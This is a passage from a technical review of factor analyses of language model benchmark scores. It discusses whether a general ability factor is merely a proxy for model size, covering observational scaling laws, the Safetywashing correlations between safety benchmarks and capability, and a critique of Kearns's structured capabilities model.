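Ilić tested whether this factor depended on the choice of tests. He repeatedly drew two separate sets of ten tests, extracted a factor from each, and compared the models' scores on the two factors. The scores correlated at 0.99 on average, which he took as confirmation of a single general factor. But this follows almost automatically from the correlations between tests, which averaged 0.84 in his main analysis. If all the tests correlate with each other at 0.84, the sums of any two separate sets of ten will correlate at 0.98. This would be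 true even if the factor reflected only model size.

Ilić then worked with the psychologist Gilles Gignac on a more careful version, which the journal *Intelligence* published in 2024. By March of that year the leaderboard had 3,862 entries, many of them near-copies. Ilić and Gignac reduced these entries to 591, partly with clustering algorithms and partly by judgement.

Ilić and Gignac based their choice of tests on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human abilities, which many psychologists use. The model places general intelligence at the top of a hierarchy and broad abilities below it. They assigned three tests to each of four broad abilities: fluid reasoning (solving new problems), subject knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge. They hypothesized that all four abilities would depend on a general factor.

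The data did not support this structure. The fitted model gave two of the four abilities a negative residual variance, which is impossible. One possible reason is that knowledge and reading were hard to separate in the leaderboard scores. The three knowledge composites correlated with each other at 0.98 or 0.99, and almost as strongly, at 0.94 to 0.96, with the two history tests, which were supposed to measure reading.

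Ilić and Gignac next tried exploratory models with one factor and with two, but neither fitted well. They settled on a bifactor model, in which every test loads on a general factor and some tests also load on a narrower factor independent of it. The narrower factor combined knowledge and reading. They also let the errors of three pairs of tests correlate, including the two history tests. This model had a CFI of 0.984 and an RMSEA of 0.089. The fit is acceptable by the conventions Kearns cites, but the RMSEA is above the limit of 0.08 that Ilić and Gignac had set.

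The good fit is weaker evidence for the replacement model than it would have been for the original four-ability model, because they built the replacement on the same data after seeing where the other models failed. The general factor does not depend on these choices, since all the correlations between tests were positive, averaging 0.73 and ranging from 0.35 to 0.99. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, and the test with the highest loading on it (0.96) was a composite of algebra and statistics questions.

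Scores on different tests are less strongly correlated in people. Ilić and Gignac cite general factors that explain 40% to 50% of the variance in human scores, and average correlations of 0.45 to 0.50 between tests. They suggest several reasons for the difference. Language models don't get tired, they process all text in the same way, and the tests had a median of 300 questions each, so the scores contained very little random error. The 12 tests also covered a narrower range of abilities than a full human test battery, and none measured spatial ability.

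Low measurement error explains part of the gap. The tests' median reliability, the share of the variance in scores that is not random error, was 0.97. Ilić and Gignac put it at about 0.75 to 0.80 in practice for human tests. If the language model tests were as noisy as human tests, the average correlation would drop from 0.73 to between 0.56 and 0.60, still higher than in people. Ilić and Gignac do not include the spread of model sizes among their reasons, though it can also strengthen the correlations.

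### How much of the general factor goes with size

Ilić and Gignac had parameter counts for 579 models and excluded the two largest, with 180 and 238 billion parameters, as outliers. Among the remaining 577, the Pearson correlation between parameter count and general ability was 0.54, with a 95% interval of 0.48 to 0.59. The Spearman correlation, which uses only the models' ranks, was 0.62.

The second figure is more comparable to Burnell's 0.70. Ilić and Gignac used the parameter count itself, not its logarithm, and the relationship was clearly curved. Ability rose steeply from about 0.1 to 10 billion parameters, levelled off between 10 and 20 billion, and rose slowly from 30 to 80 billion. A straight line fits this curve badly, so the Pearson correlation understates the link. The rank correlation is the same with or without the logarithm.

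The narrower factor for knowledge and reading tracked size less closely, with a Pearson correlation of 0.11 and a Spearman correlation of 0.42. It rose up to roughly 15 billion parameters and did not rise further among the largest models. This is limited evidence against the idea that size mainly improves factual knowledge, because the factor covers only what the knowledge and reading tests share beyond general ability, and general ability already predicts knowledge scores very well in these data.

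Neither correlation shows how much of the average correlation of 0.73 between tests would remain among models of the same size. Ilić and Gignac don't report this, but we can estimate it from their averages if we assume that size affects the tests only through the general factor. A typical test has a loading of 0.81 on that factor, so its correlation with size should be 0.81 × 0.54 = 0.44. The partial correlation between two typical tests is then

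(0.73 − 0.44²) / (1 − 0.44²) = 0.67

Using the Spearman figure of 0.62 instead of 0.54 gives 0.64. Removing size therefore lowers the average correlation between tests only slightly, from 0.73 to about 0.64–0.67. If the general factor were only size, the same calculation would give 0.22.

This estimate is rough because it applies averages to tests that differ a good deal, and its second version mixes Pearson and Spearman correlations. It also ignores any effect of size through the narrower factor, and a partial correlation removes only a linear effect. Still, the errors would have to be very large to bring 0.64 near 0.22, so most of what these tests have in common does not depend on parameter count.

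These two calculations don't show that size explains Burnell's results but not Ilić and Gignac's, because they use different kinds of correlation. The calculation for Burnell's data uses correlations between factors, each of which already captures what its own tests have in common, while the one for Ilić and Gignac's data uses correlations between single tests. Two comprehension tests in Burnell's data could still correlate strongly among models of equal size, even if comprehension and reasoning did not.

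The samples also differ. Burnell and colleagues' models came from a handful of developers and had sizes spread over three powers of ten. Half of Ilić and Gignac's models had 7.24 billion parameters or fewer, and most entries on that leaderboard descend from a few base models. When sizes are close together, size can account for less of the variance, and shared ancestry for more. The 0.64 to 0.67 that remains could therefore come from anything that makes a model better or worse on all 12 tests, as data quality does in World B, so it isn't necessarily general ability either.

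### How the researchers interpreted the correlation

Burnell and colleagues saw the correlations with size as support for scaling laws. They thought that models get better at comprehension, language modelling and reasoning as they get larger, much as studies in cognitive science have linked brain size to intelligence. Earlier research had found that size mattered a great deal for some tasks and not at all for others. Burnell and colleagues suggested that this might be partly because the tasks depend on different abilities, since the three abilities they found had different relationships to size. This is a sensible hypothesis, but it depends on the differences between the factors being real, and 29 models are too few to show that.

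Ilić and Gignac had predicted that size would correlate positively with general ability, and they treat parameter count as a predictor of a real capacity. They argue that larger models capture more complex patterns, which improves performance in general and not only on particular tasks. They compare this to research linking animals' cognitive ability to the density and connectivity of their neurons.

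Ilić and Gignac also use the animal comparison to explain the flattening curve. Primates have densely packed neurons, but their abilities also depend on how those neurons are connected and organised. Similarly, they write, extra parameters should not be expected to help much unless the training data grows in proportion. They say other traits must also affect performance, including the quantity and quality of data, the architecture and fine-tuning, but they could not study these because too few developers publish the details.

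They are more careful about what the general factor measures than about its link with size. They call it "artificial general ability" and avoid the word "intelligence", partly because the tests were all verbal. They also say the factor may reflect achievement, meaning what a model learned in training, rather than an ability to deal with new problems.

Neither study considers that size might produce the factor without any general ability. Kearns's objection that abilities estimated this way become proxies for parameter count fits Burnell's comprehension factor fairly well, especially with the corrected sizes. It fits Ilić and Gignac's general factor less well, since about 60% of its variance is unrelated to size, based on the Spearman correlation. Both results are compatible with the researchers' own interpretation, that a real ability grows with size.

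*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a factor analysis, inspired by Burnell's, of 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. A single factor explained 75% of the variance, with loadings above 0.76 on every benchmark. The paper calls this strong evidence of a general capability, and also a sign that many current benchmarks measure the same thing.

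## Principal components used as a stand-in for scale

Burnell and colleagues, like Ilić and Gignac, extracted their factors before comparing them with size. Two studies from 2024 instead expected the first principal component to follow scale. One used it in place of training compute in scaling laws, and the other used it to find out which AI safety benchmarks mostly reward larger, more capable models.

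### Three equations from compute to scores

An ordinary scaling law needs several models that a developer trained in the same way at different sizes, and most families have only three to five. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, pooled many families instead. They collected the scores of 77 base models (models without instruction tuning) from 21 families on eight benchmarks, and assumed three relationships:

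S = θ log C + ν

B = γ · S

log(E / (1 − E)) = β · S + α

C is a model's training compute. S is its capability vector, a short list of numbers describing what the model can do. θ and ν are the same for all models in a family but differ between families. B is the model's result on one of the eight benchmarks, and γ is the same for every model. E, which Ruan and colleagues want to predict, is the model's error rate on some other task. The left side of the third equation is the transformation that straightened the S-shaped curves in the worked example.

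Compute appears only in the first equation, so it can affect a score only by changing S. This is the single-ability reading of World B extended to several abilities. Ruan and colleagues assume this reading, and correlations alone can't confirm it.

Ruan and colleagues estimate S with a PCA of the eight benchmarks. The first component explains nearly 80% of the variance and the first three about 97%. These shares aren't strictly comparable with those in earlier studies, because Ruan and colleagues centre the scores but do not rescale them. Benchmarks with a wide spread of scores therefore count for more.

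Ruan and colleagues describe the first component as general capability, the second as reasoning and the third as programming. The second may be partly a difficulty factor. Their published formulas imply that it has positive weights on GSM8K, MMLU (a test of general knowledge) and HumanEval (a coding test), and a negative weight on HellaSwag. They note that large models are close to the ceiling on HellaSwag, while small ones do no better than chance on MMLU and GSM8K. Size alone can produce such a component, as it did with the four tests in the worked example.

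### Families differ in what they get from their compute

Within a model family, the first principal component rises almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, with an R² (the share of the variance that the line explains) above 0.9. When a developer trained the whole family on the same amount of text, the component also rises almost linearly with the logarithm of parameter count, so it can hardly be told apart from size. All eight Pythia models, for example, were trained on 300 billion tokens, so their log compute and log size differ only by a constant, and the R² is identical for both.

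An R² of 0.9 is a lenient standard for the smallest families. If a family has three models evenly spaced in log compute and their scores rise with size, R² is at least 0.75. Families with more models, such as Pythia and OPT with eight each, are better evidence.

Between families, the component does not reliably follow size. Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, and Pythia 12B took almost the same compute to train. Phi-2 scores 58% on MMLU and Pythia 12B scores 26%, which is about the rate expected from guessing. The first equation represents this as a difference in θ and ν, which Ruan and colleagues interpret as a family's efficiency in turning compute into capability.

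To compare models from different families, they ask how much compute a Llama-2 model would have needed to match a given model. They first fit the third equation to all the families, which gives each model a single number, P = β · S + α. They then fit a line through the three Llama-2 models, P = w log C + b, and solve it for compute:

log C̄ = (P − b) / w

For GSM8K, with the models answering without step-by-step reasoning, the published values are w = 1.09 and b = −4.77. Compute is in units of 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and logarithms are base 10. Phi-2's benchmark scores give P = −1.74, so its log C̄ is (−1.74 + 4.77)/1.09 = 2.78, and its Llama-2-equivalent compute is about 600 units. The table applies the same formula to five other models.

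| Model | Parameters (billions) | Actual compute (10²¹ operations) | Llama-2-equivalent compute (our calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 7 | 84 | 79 |
| Llama-2 70B | 70 | 840 | 840 |
| BLOOM | 176 | 387 | 44 |
| OPT 66B | 66 | 71 | 21 |
| Pythia 12B | 12 | 22 | 21 |
| Phi-2 | 2.7 | 23 | 600 |

BLOOM has 25 times as many parameters as Llama-2 7B but only about half its equivalent compute. These are deliberately extreme cases. Ruan and colleagues plot the first component against log compute and report that most models follow a clear common trend, with Phi as the obvious outlier. They think this is probably because Phi's developers used other models to write some of its training text, and the total leaves out the compute for that. Leaked test questions could also make a model family look efficient, and Ruan and colleagues say their assumptions do not allow for this.

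Efficiency also depends on the task. On GSM8K, Phi-2 performs like a Llama-2 model with about 27 times its compute. The formula for three-digit subtraction gives a multiple of only about 4.

### Predicting new scores from components or from size

Ruan and colleagues tested their method on tasks that earlier researchers had called "emergent" because scores seemed to jump once models reached a certain size. The tasks included unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian and doing arithmetic. They fitted the equations to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2 7B, then predicted the scores of the 30 larger ones.

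The first three components predicted these scores much better than training compute did, and parameter count did worse than compute. When Ruan and colleagues moved the cutoff between the two groups of models, the components had much lower overall error in seven of eight set-ups. Compute predicted scores reasonably well on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, perhaps because averaging over many tasks removes noise.

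They also published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions were reasonably accurate, though somewhat off for GSM8K without step-by-step reasoning.

In World A of the worked example, a fifth test of the same kind correlates at 0.70 with log size but at only 0.62 with the sum of the first four tests. Size is the better predictor because the sum is just a noisy measure of it. In World B, where data quality also affects every test, the sum is the better predictor, at 0.82 against 0.70 for log size. Components that predict new scores better than size must therefore contain something besides size.

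This is good evidence that benchmark scores have information in common that scale does not capture. It is weaker evidence about the first component alone, because the advantage over compute was most consistent when three components were used. The additional information may not reflect ability, since a model family whose training data included test questions could do well on both the eight benchmarks and the new tasks.

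Kearns accepts that observational scaling laws predict better than laws based on compute or parameter count, and tests them against a structured capabilities model (described in the next section).

### Tables with most of the scores missing

Ruan and colleagues were missing less than 1% of the scores in their data. Score tables for recent models have many more gaps, because developers choose which benchmarks to report. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) gathered public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, but found scores for only 23.3% of the model-benchmark pairs.

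Their method, BenchPress, straightens the scores with the same transformation as before. It predicts a missing score from the model's average, the benchmark's average and a correction based on two factors. To test it, they hid half of each model's known scores and compared the predictions with the true values.

| Method | Median error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| BenchPress | 4.63 |
| Observational scaling laws, using the eight benchmarks with the most scores | 5.94 |
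| Observational scaling laws, after filling in the whole table | 12.17 |

The last result is worse than guessing each benchmark's average, since that guess misses by 10 to 11 points. Observational scaling laws need a fixed set of benchmarks that nearly every model has taken and don't use a model's other scores, whereas BenchPress uses whatever scores a model has. Zeng and Papailiopoulos add that the older method is better suited to predicting a much stronger model's scores from those of weaker ones when the table contains no model of similar strength. Ruan and colleagues had set out to do this.

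Two factors gave the lowest error both before and after the transformation. This suggests the second factor in these newer data is not just a by-product of curved scores, as it might be in Ruan and colleagues' PCA. The second factor separates long-context and coding tests from web search and competition mathematics, and it does not rank the models by strength.

All 133 benchmarks have weights of the same sign on the first factor. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are at the top, and the 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 are at the bottom. That order would fit a size factor, but it would also fit steady improvement in training methods, since the older GPT-3.5 Turbo is near the bottom too. Parameter counts are public for only 25 of the 84 models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used these counts to test whether larger models are easier to predict and found no clear association, but they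 did not compare the factor with size.

### A capabilities score for checking safety benchmarks

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether popular AI safety benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability. They standardised models' scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, then extracted the first principal component. Each model's position on this component is its "capabilities score".

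The component explained 70.8% of the variance among 26 chat models and 78.3% among 27 base models. The 12 benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 among the chat models, so the row-sum formula gives (1 + 11 × 0.675)/12, or about 70%, which is close to the 70.8% observed.

The capabilities score follows scale very closely. Among the base models, its rank correlation with training compute was 0.965. Ren and colleagues don't report a correlation with parameter count, but it can be calculated from the scores they list for every model and the sizes in the models' names. Without three models that use only some of their parameters for each token, that rank correlation is 0.92 for the base models and 0.88 for the chat models.

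This seems to conflict with the large differences in efficiency that Ruan and colleagues found, but Ren and colleagues did not include OPT, BLOOM, Pythia or Phi, the families with the most unusual results in the table of equivalent compute. When developers use broadly similar training methods, models trained with more compute nearly always score higher on the component.

They then calculated the rank correlation between the capabilities score and each safety benchmark, with the benchmarks scored so that higher means safer. They did the same with training compute, which they could find or estimate for 21 of the 26 chat models.

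| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities score | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 | 0.80 |
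| CrowS-Pairs | Social stereotypes | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| GCG | Resisting automatically generated attacks | −0.28 | −0.09 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 | −0.91 |

About half of the benchmarks they examined correlated strongly with capability. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 0.815 between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, American college admission tests meant to measure much the same thing.

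A benchmark's correlation with capability can depend on which of its questions are scored. Half of BBQ's questions don't contain enough information to answer, so a model has to avoid falling back on a stereotype. Scores on this half correlate with capability at −0.37. In the other half, the text supplies the answer, and the correlation is 0.77. This second half is close to a reading test, which may be why BBQ was grouped with the reasoning tests in the analyses by Burnell and colleagues and by Desai and colleagues.

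### How a larger model can pass for a safer one

Suppose a developer trains a bigger version of its model without working on honesty, then reports the rise in its TruthfulQA score as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. The rise can be large. In Ruan and colleagues' data, the smallest Qwen1.5 base model, with 0.5 billion parameters, scores 38% on TruthfulQA, and the one with 72 billion scores 60%.

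The mathematics of one safety measure makes the problem especially clear. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, where lower is better, and which Ren and colleagues split into two terms:

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

Here c is the model's confidence and p is how often it is right at that confidence. Only the first term measures calibration. A weak model that is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A stronger model that is always 95% confident but right only 90% of the time is overconfident, yet it gets a better score of 0.0025 + 0.09 = 0.0925.

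Across chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.955. The score's first term alone, taken as a root mean square, correlated at only 0.20. Ren and colleagues recommend measures like the second, which are designed to exclude capability, and want developers of new safety benchmarks to report how strongly their benchmarks correlate with capability.

Benchmarks like the Brier score may work well if researchers compare safety methods on the same model, since the model's size then can't affect the comparison. Ren and colleagues agree about the Brier score but doubt that a norm of comparing this way would last. In image recognition, they say, early measures of robustness controlled for capability, but later work drifted back to measures that did not.

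### What a correlation with capability can show

Ren and colleagues interpret a high correlation between a safety benchmark and their capabilities score as a sign that the benchmark probably measures capability. But two different traits that both improve with scale would also correlate. TruthfulQA correlates with compute at 0.83, and among base models the capabilities score correlates with compute at 0.965. If the second figure also holds among chat models, and TruthfulQA and the capabilities score share nothing except scale, they should correlate with each other at 0.83 × 0.965 = 0.80. The observed figure is 0.81. TruthfulQA could therefore be measuring only accuracy or a separate trait of truthfulness that improves with scale, and these numbers fit both explanations about equally well.

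Their practical argument holds despite this objection. If truthfulness improves whenever developers scale up their models, safety researchers may do more good by working on problems that scaling does not solve, whichever explanation is right. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good. Nor, they add, do better scores from more capable models mean lower overall risk, since the same models know more about weapons.

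*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that safety benchmarks involve a judgement about potential harm, so GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 simply because it is capable enough to help design a weapon. The strong negative correlation for WMDP is what a safety benchmark should show on this view, but it still means that scale largely determines the score.

The correlations also depend on which models are in the sample. Among the Pythia models, TruthfulQA scores fall from 48% to 33% as size rises from 0.07 to 12 billion parameters, the opposite of the trend in Qwen1.5. Across Ren and colleagues' base models, which include Qwen1.5 but not Pythia, TruthfulQA scores have a correlation of 0.70 with capability. Small samples add random error. Discrim-Eval, a test of discrimination in decisions such as loan approvals, has a correlation of 0.33 with capability, which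 Ren and colleagues count as low. With 26 models, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from roughly −0.07 to 0.64.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found this instability in tests of AI agents. In one of their benchmarks, R-Judge, a model decides whether records of an agent's actions are safe. The share of safe records that a model correctly identified had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU scores across their first nine models, but only 0.16 across 20 models.

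The choice of metric also affected the correlation. Across the same 20 models, R-Judge's official metric, F1, correlated with MMLU at 0.76. F1 gives credit for catching unsafe records but no direct credit for recognising safe ones, so a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

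## Putting parameter count inside the factor model

Kearns, in his Oxford master's thesis, argues that factor analyses and observational scaling laws both infer abilities from scores alone, and so wrongly mix the effect of model size into their estimates of ability. He proposes a factor model that includes each language model's parameter count, and reports that the dominant factor then disappears. The thesis is the most direct attempt so far to show that the general factor in language models is a proxy for size, but several of its own results suggest that it is not.

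### Nineteen tasks with the size curve removed

The second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard had 4,576 entries when it stopped taking submissions in March 2025. Kearns dropped 181 with incomplete results and collected the scores of the remaining 4,395 on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set on which earlier language models had done no better than the average human rater. In Snarks, the language model has to pick which of two sentences is sarcastic. In Tracking shuffled objects, it has to work out who is holding which ball after a series of swaps. All the tasks are multiple choice, with 2 to 19 options. The evaluation software takes the option to which the language model gives the highest probability, so even the weakest entry gets some answers right by luck.

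The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. The highest was 0.93, between Penguins in a table and Reasoning about colored objects, which both involve looking up the attributes of listed objects. The lowest was 0.11, between Sports understanding and Web of lies, a logic puzzle about who is telling the truth.

Kearns then fitted an S-shaped curve to each task's scores against log size. The share of variance explained by size ranged from 12% in Web of lies to 52% in Ruin names, where the language model has to spot the funny misspelling of a film or band name. He subtracted each curve from the scores and correlated what was left. This avoids the problem that curved scores caused for partial correlations in the worked example.

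The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few correlations became slightly negative. The largest eigenvalue, which is the variance of the first principal component, fell from 11.70 to 9.34. The total variance of 19 standardised tasks is 19, so the component's share fell from about 62% to 49%.

The drop from 0.64 to 0.48 makes size look less important than it is, because removing size also shrinks the variance against which the remaining correlations are measured. Suppose size accounts for the same share q of the variance in every task. The partial correlation formula then gives

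(0.64 − q) / (1 − q) = 0.48

so q is about 0.31. Of the original correlation of 0.64, size contributes 0.31 and other shared influences contribute 0.33, or about half each.

Size therefore matters a lot here, and more than it seemed to in Ilić and Gignac's data. But with size removed, a single component still explains about half of the variance in 19 quite different tasks. If the general factor were only size, removing size would have eliminated it. As in World B, what remains is not necessarily general ability.

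### The structured capabilities model

In the factor model x = Lf + e, the factor scores f can take any values that fit the data. Kearns replaces them with a function of size:

x = L(w log n) + e

Here n is a language model's parameter count, and w contains one number per factor, which measures how strongly that factor depends on size. He calls this the structured capabilities model.

Taken literally, the equation does not allow abilities to vary independently of size, because every factor is a multiple of log size. Suppose w is 0.5 for one factor and 0.8 for another. A language model with a log size of 2 would score 1.0 and 1.6 on the two factors, and one with a log size of 3 would score 1.5 and 2.4. Both factors would rank all language models in the same order. Adding more factors would not help, because the product Lw is a single number for each task, so the whole model reduces to one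 straight line per task.

The missing piece is the part of each factor that does not depend on size. Statisticians call a factor model with outside predictors a MIMIC model, for "multiple indicators, multiple causes". *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* gives its standard form as two equations, which in the notation used here are

f = w log n + z

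x = Lf + e

The term z allows two language models of the same size to differ in ability. Kearns mentions such a residual in the text but attributes it to e, which contains only the errors of individual tasks. The model he fitted must have included z, since his factors do not correlate perfectly with log size. His software, the R package lavaan, adds the term by default. The mistake is therefore probably in the printed equation, not the results.

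With z restored, this model extends the single-ability reading of World B to several abilities. It splits each ability into a part that log size predicts and a part that it doesn't, and both parts still belong to the ability.

Kearns describes size as an "upstream cause" of capabilities, but he also says his data are purely observational and cannot support causal claims. *Comparing multiple statistical software for multiple-indicator, multiple-cause modeling* says that MIMIC models in general cannot support causal claims either, and that they assume the outside predictors are measured without error. A leaderboard entry with the wrong parameter count would violate that assumption.

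### Earlier models that put size behind skills

Kearns calls his model the first to extract interpretable and generalisable capabilities from a large collection of benchmark results. The basic idea of making latent skills depend on size is older, however. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, assumed that a few skills lie behind the scores on 12 benchmarks, and modelled each skill as

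skill = α + β₁ log s + β₂ log t + β₃ (log s)(log t)

where s is the parameter count and t the number of training tokens. The intercept α differs between model families and measures how efficiently a family turns scale into skill. The slopes are the same for every family. The last term allows the benefit of more parameters to depend on the amount of training text, which a model based only on total compute can't do. Maia Polo and colleagues point out that their model is closely related to factor analysis.

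Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, developed this approach further. They treat the family term as a random quantity with one value per skill, and they fix the meaning of each skill in advance by choosing some benchmarks that are allowed to depend only on that skill. They also model the scores directly, as scattered around an S-shaped curve, so scores below the guessing rate, which are a difficulty for Kearns, need no special treatment.

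In both of these models, the part of a skill that doesn't depend on scale is the same for every language model in a family, so two language models with the same family, size and number of training tokens must have the same skills. The structured capabilities model is more flexible because its z can be different for every language model. But Kearns has no family terms, so his analysis treats a base model and its many fine-tunes as independent cases.

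### What made the dominant factor disappear

Kearns compared four factor models, each with five factors. Two used the raw scores and two used transformed scores. In each pair, one included log size and the other did not. The transformation straightens the S-shaped curves by replacing a score p with log((p − c)/(1 − p)), where c is the guessing rate. (The full version also rescales and shifts each task, which doesn't affect the correlations between tasks.)

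He chose five factors by parallel analysis, which keeps only factors with larger eigenvalues than random data with the same dimensions would produce. After he removed the size curves, the same method gave six factors, although the sixth barely qualified. If the original factors had mainly reflected model size, removing the curves should have left fewer factors.

| Scores | Log size included? | Share of common variance, largest factors | R² of those factors with log size |
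|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 72%, 16% | 0.474, 0.419 |
| Raw | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |
| Transformed | No | 41%, 37%, 14% | 0.534, 0.372, 0.385 |
| Transformed | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% | 0.379, 0.554, 0.416 |

Kearns bases his main claim on the first and last rows. The dominant factor explains 72% of the common variance in the plain factor model, and no factor explains more than 41% in the full structured model. He concludes that including parameter count reveals the dominant factor to be an illusion.

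But the second of those models both includes size and uses transformed scores. The third row separates the two changes. With transformed scores and without size, the shares are already 41%, 37% and 14%. Adding size then changes them by at most one percentage point. So the transformation, or something that came with it, broke up the dominant factor.

Adding size hardly changed how closely the factors follow size, either. The two largest factors have nearly equal shares and, judging by their R² values, appear to have swapped places between the third and fourth rows. If so, R² rose from 0.534 to 0.554, from 0.372 to 0.379, and from 0.385 to 0.416.

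One would expect this from the equations, because the tasks still have the same correlations with each other and the factors still have to explain them. Adding log size as a predictor of a factor is no reason for that factor to split in two. The one missing result, for raw scores with size included, would settle the matter. If the 72% factor survived there, including size did not cause its disappearance elsewhere.

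The general factor may still be there despite the smaller shares. Kearns used a rotation that allows the factors to correlate, but he does not report their correlations. All three large factors in the last row rise with log size, so even if they had nothing else in common, the correlations between them would be about 0.40 to 0.48. A second factor analysis, of the factors themselves, could then find a general factor above all three, which is how psychologists often model general intelligence.

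Rotation may also explain part of the change from 72% to 41%, since it can spread one strong component over several factors, as it did in Burnell and colleagues' analysis. Eigenvalues don't depend on rotation, so they would show whether the transformation really weakened the first component. Kearns gives them for the raw scores and for the scores with the size curves removed, but not for the transformed scores.

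### Whether the 72% factor was a proxy for size

Log size explained less than half of the variance in the dominant factor (R² = 0.474). Kearns admits that this looks moderate but notes that it is close to the highest R² for any single task, 0.52.

That comparison sets too low a standard. As in World A, a factor that reflects only size should follow size much more closely than single tests do. For the sum of 19 tasks, the squared correlation with log size is

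19q / (1 + 18r)

where q is the share of each task's variance that goes with size and r is the average correlation between tasks. The earlier estimate for q was 0.31. If the tasks had nothing but size in common, r would also be 0.31, and the formula gives 0.90. With the actual r of 0.64, it gives 0.47.

The second figure is almost identical to the 0.474 that Kearns found. The match is partly luck, since a factor is not exactly a sum and q is only a rough average. But the observed value is far below 0.90, so the dominant factor behaved like the general factor in World B, with size as one large influence among others.

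The other factors also make it hard to single out the dominant one as the proxy. In the same plain model, the second factor had an R² of 0.419, not much lower. In the structured model, one of the factors that Kearns treats as a genuine capability has an R² of 0.554, higher than that of the factor he rejects. He accepts this because his model assumes that capabilities grow with size. But if a capability can grow with size, the dominant factor's correlation with size is no reason to dismiss that factor.

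### What the better AIC and BIC show

Kearns also argues that the models with size are statistically better. He uses the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, which reward a model for making the data probable and penalise it for each parameter it estimates:

AIC = 2d − 2 ln ℓ

BIC = d ln m − 2 ln ℓ

Here d is the number of estimated parameters, m is the number of language models, and ℓ is the likelihood, the probability density that the fitted model assigns to the data. Lower AIC and BIC values are better. For the transformed scores, including size lowered the AIC from 222,038 to 218,743 and the BIC from 222,703 to 219,439.

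These are large improvements. The five extra parameters, one per factor, add only 10 points to the AIC and 42 to the BIC, so −2 ln ℓ must have fallen by about 3,305.

However, the published values imply 104 estimated parameters without size and 109 with it. All five extra parameters are needed to connect size to the factors, which leaves none to describe the distribution of size itself. The improvement therefore comes from giving the second model the sizes of the language models whose scores it predicts, information the first model lacks. Knowing people's heights likewise improves predictions of their weights without making weight a proxy for height.

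For normally distributed variables, an improvement of 3,305 across 4,395 language models corresponds to an R² of 1 − exp(−3,305/4,395), or 0.53, between log size and the factors combined. This is consistent with the correlations Kearns had already reported. The AIC and BIC confirm that size predicts the scores, which nobody disputes. Adding release date would probably have improved both criteria too, if newer models tend to score higher.

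They also can't show whether a general factor exists, because none of the four models tests for one. All four have five factors and let every task load on every factor. Kearns writes that modelling a latent general capability harms explanatory power, but testing that claim would require comparing models with and without a general factor. On the leaderboard's six main benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues found that models with a general factor and several narrower ones did best on most of the traditional measures of fit.

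### Why absolute fit got worse

On the RMSEA and other measures of absolute fit, the models that included size did slightly worse.

| Scores | Log size included? | χ² | Degrees of freedom | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | about 2,990 | 86 | 0.088 |
| Raw | Yes | 3,615 | 100 | 0.089 |
| Transformed | No | 1,547 | 86 | 0.062 |
| Transformed | Yes | 2,127 | 100 | 0.068 |

χ² measures the total misfit, and the degrees of freedom are the number of observed quantities minus the number of estimated parameters. (The degrees of freedom and the first χ² follow from the other published figures.) All four models are acceptable by the conventions that Kearns cites, and the best is the transformed model without size.

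A model without size has to reproduce the 190 variances and covariances among the 19 tasks. A model with size also has to reproduce the 19 covariances between the tasks and log size, with only five more parameters. Fitting these extra covariances raised χ² by 580 on the transformed scores.

The added misfit means that five factors do not fully explain how size relates to the tasks. Scores on some tasks rise faster or more slowly with size than the tasks' loadings predict, as with the fifth test in World B. For example, movie recommendation requires facts about films, and larger models may store more of those facts than their reasoning ability would suggest.

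A MIMIC model can allow for this. *Comparing multiple statistical software for multiple-indicator, multiple-cause modeling* describes how researchers find test questions that favour one group over another of equal ability by adding direct paths from an outside variable, such as gender, to individual questions. Direct paths from size to the tasks, which Kearns did not include, would show which tasks benefit from size in ways the factors don't capture.

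It is not unusual for two kinds of fit measure to favour different models. Preacher, Zhang and colleagues (2013) similarly note that a researcher looking for the approximately correct number of factors may reach a different answer from one looking for the number most likely to replicate. They recommend deciding on the goal before choosing the measure. Including size clearly helps to predict scores, but neither set of numbers is much use for finding out whether the general factor is real.

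### Three abilities or three levels of difficulty

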